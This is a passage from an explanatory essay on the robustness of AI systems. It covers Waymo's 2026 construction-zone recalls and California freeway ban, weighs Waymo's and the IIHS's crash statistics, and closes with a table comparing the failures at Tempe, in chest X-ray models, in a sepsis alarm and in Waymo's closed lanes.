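On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the taxis from the state's freeways and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

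Waymo reported failures at construction zones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle recalls. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

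The first would be a failure of perception and the second a failure of decision-making. Waymo addressed both with new software that recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway rides on 25 June.

Despite the earlier measure, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways. Waymo has thus narrowed the operational design domain until it can show that the system works on freeways.

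The second November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of them, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If the car dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software discarded what it had observed moments earlier. Waymo had finished installing the fix for this recall by 6 November.

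Two earlier recalls point to faults in decision-making more than in perception, which a better camera model alone would not have corrected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped for school buses but set off again while the lights were still flashing.

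The school-bus fix also seems to have been inadequate. NHTSA is investigating whether it failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the known violations came after Waymo installed it.

Scenario tests are most likely to reveal such faults before use, since cones, closure signs and school buses are all foreseeable. Showing that a repair has worked is harder. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to test them on about 3,000 varied closures, real or staged, without their entering any. California will lift its ban once Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That phrase doesn't specify how many closures would be enough, just as the AI Act doesn't specify how much robustness is "appropriate".

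### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). It puts the reduction in crashes with serious injuries at 95%, with about three instead of an expected 58.

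These are Waymo's own calculations, and they depend on some choices. Waymo raises the figure for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. Waymo also adjusts for the streets its cars use most, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others.

An independent assessment also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds that a person would normally report to the police. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where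 the sample was small.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. At least two of the three had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion. The study is not fully independent, because the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo. Still, hiding crashes with injuries would be difficult and would break federal reporting rules.

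Some critics argue that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against an average fleet with many old ones, and so partly measures the benefit of automatic braking. This matters for judging whether the software drives better than a person in an equally modern car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who benefits whether the improvement comes from the software or the braking. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says that totals of this kind can understate rare situations, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

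Koopman's point applies to the closed lanes. Nobody was hurt in the 11 incidents in the autumn, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes. The human benchmark and the IIHS study also leave out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. The cars can therefore injure far fewer people on city streets and still have posed what California's regulator called an "imminent hazard" to construction workers on freeways.

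### Where the faults lay

| Case | Model | Specification | System design | Supervision | Check that could have revealed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Changing labels | No provision for jaywalkers | Lost tracking history; delayed braking; Volvo's braking off | Distracted operator; crew cut to one | Hazard assessment and one staged crossing |
| Chest X-rays | Relied on the source of the image | Labels tied to hospitals in the data | Not in use | Not in use | Disease rates by hospital; images from another hospital |
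| Sepsis alarm | Poor ranking of patients | Possibly the definition of sepsis | Too many false alarms | Probably weakened by them | Silent trial in each hospital |
| Waymo's closed lanes | Construction zones missed in some cases | Wrong priority among hazards in some cases | Repair that did not hold | No driver; remote help | Many varied closures, repeated after each repair |

All four systems lacked robustness to some form of ordinary variation, such as a person crossing in the wrong place, a different hospital or a row of cones. None of the failures involved an attacker, and a proof of local robustness probably would not have prevented any of them. Explanations helped to identify the cause in the X-ray case. In Tempe, investigators relied on recorded data and a readable design, and at Michigan it was enough to compare the system's output with patients' diagnoses.
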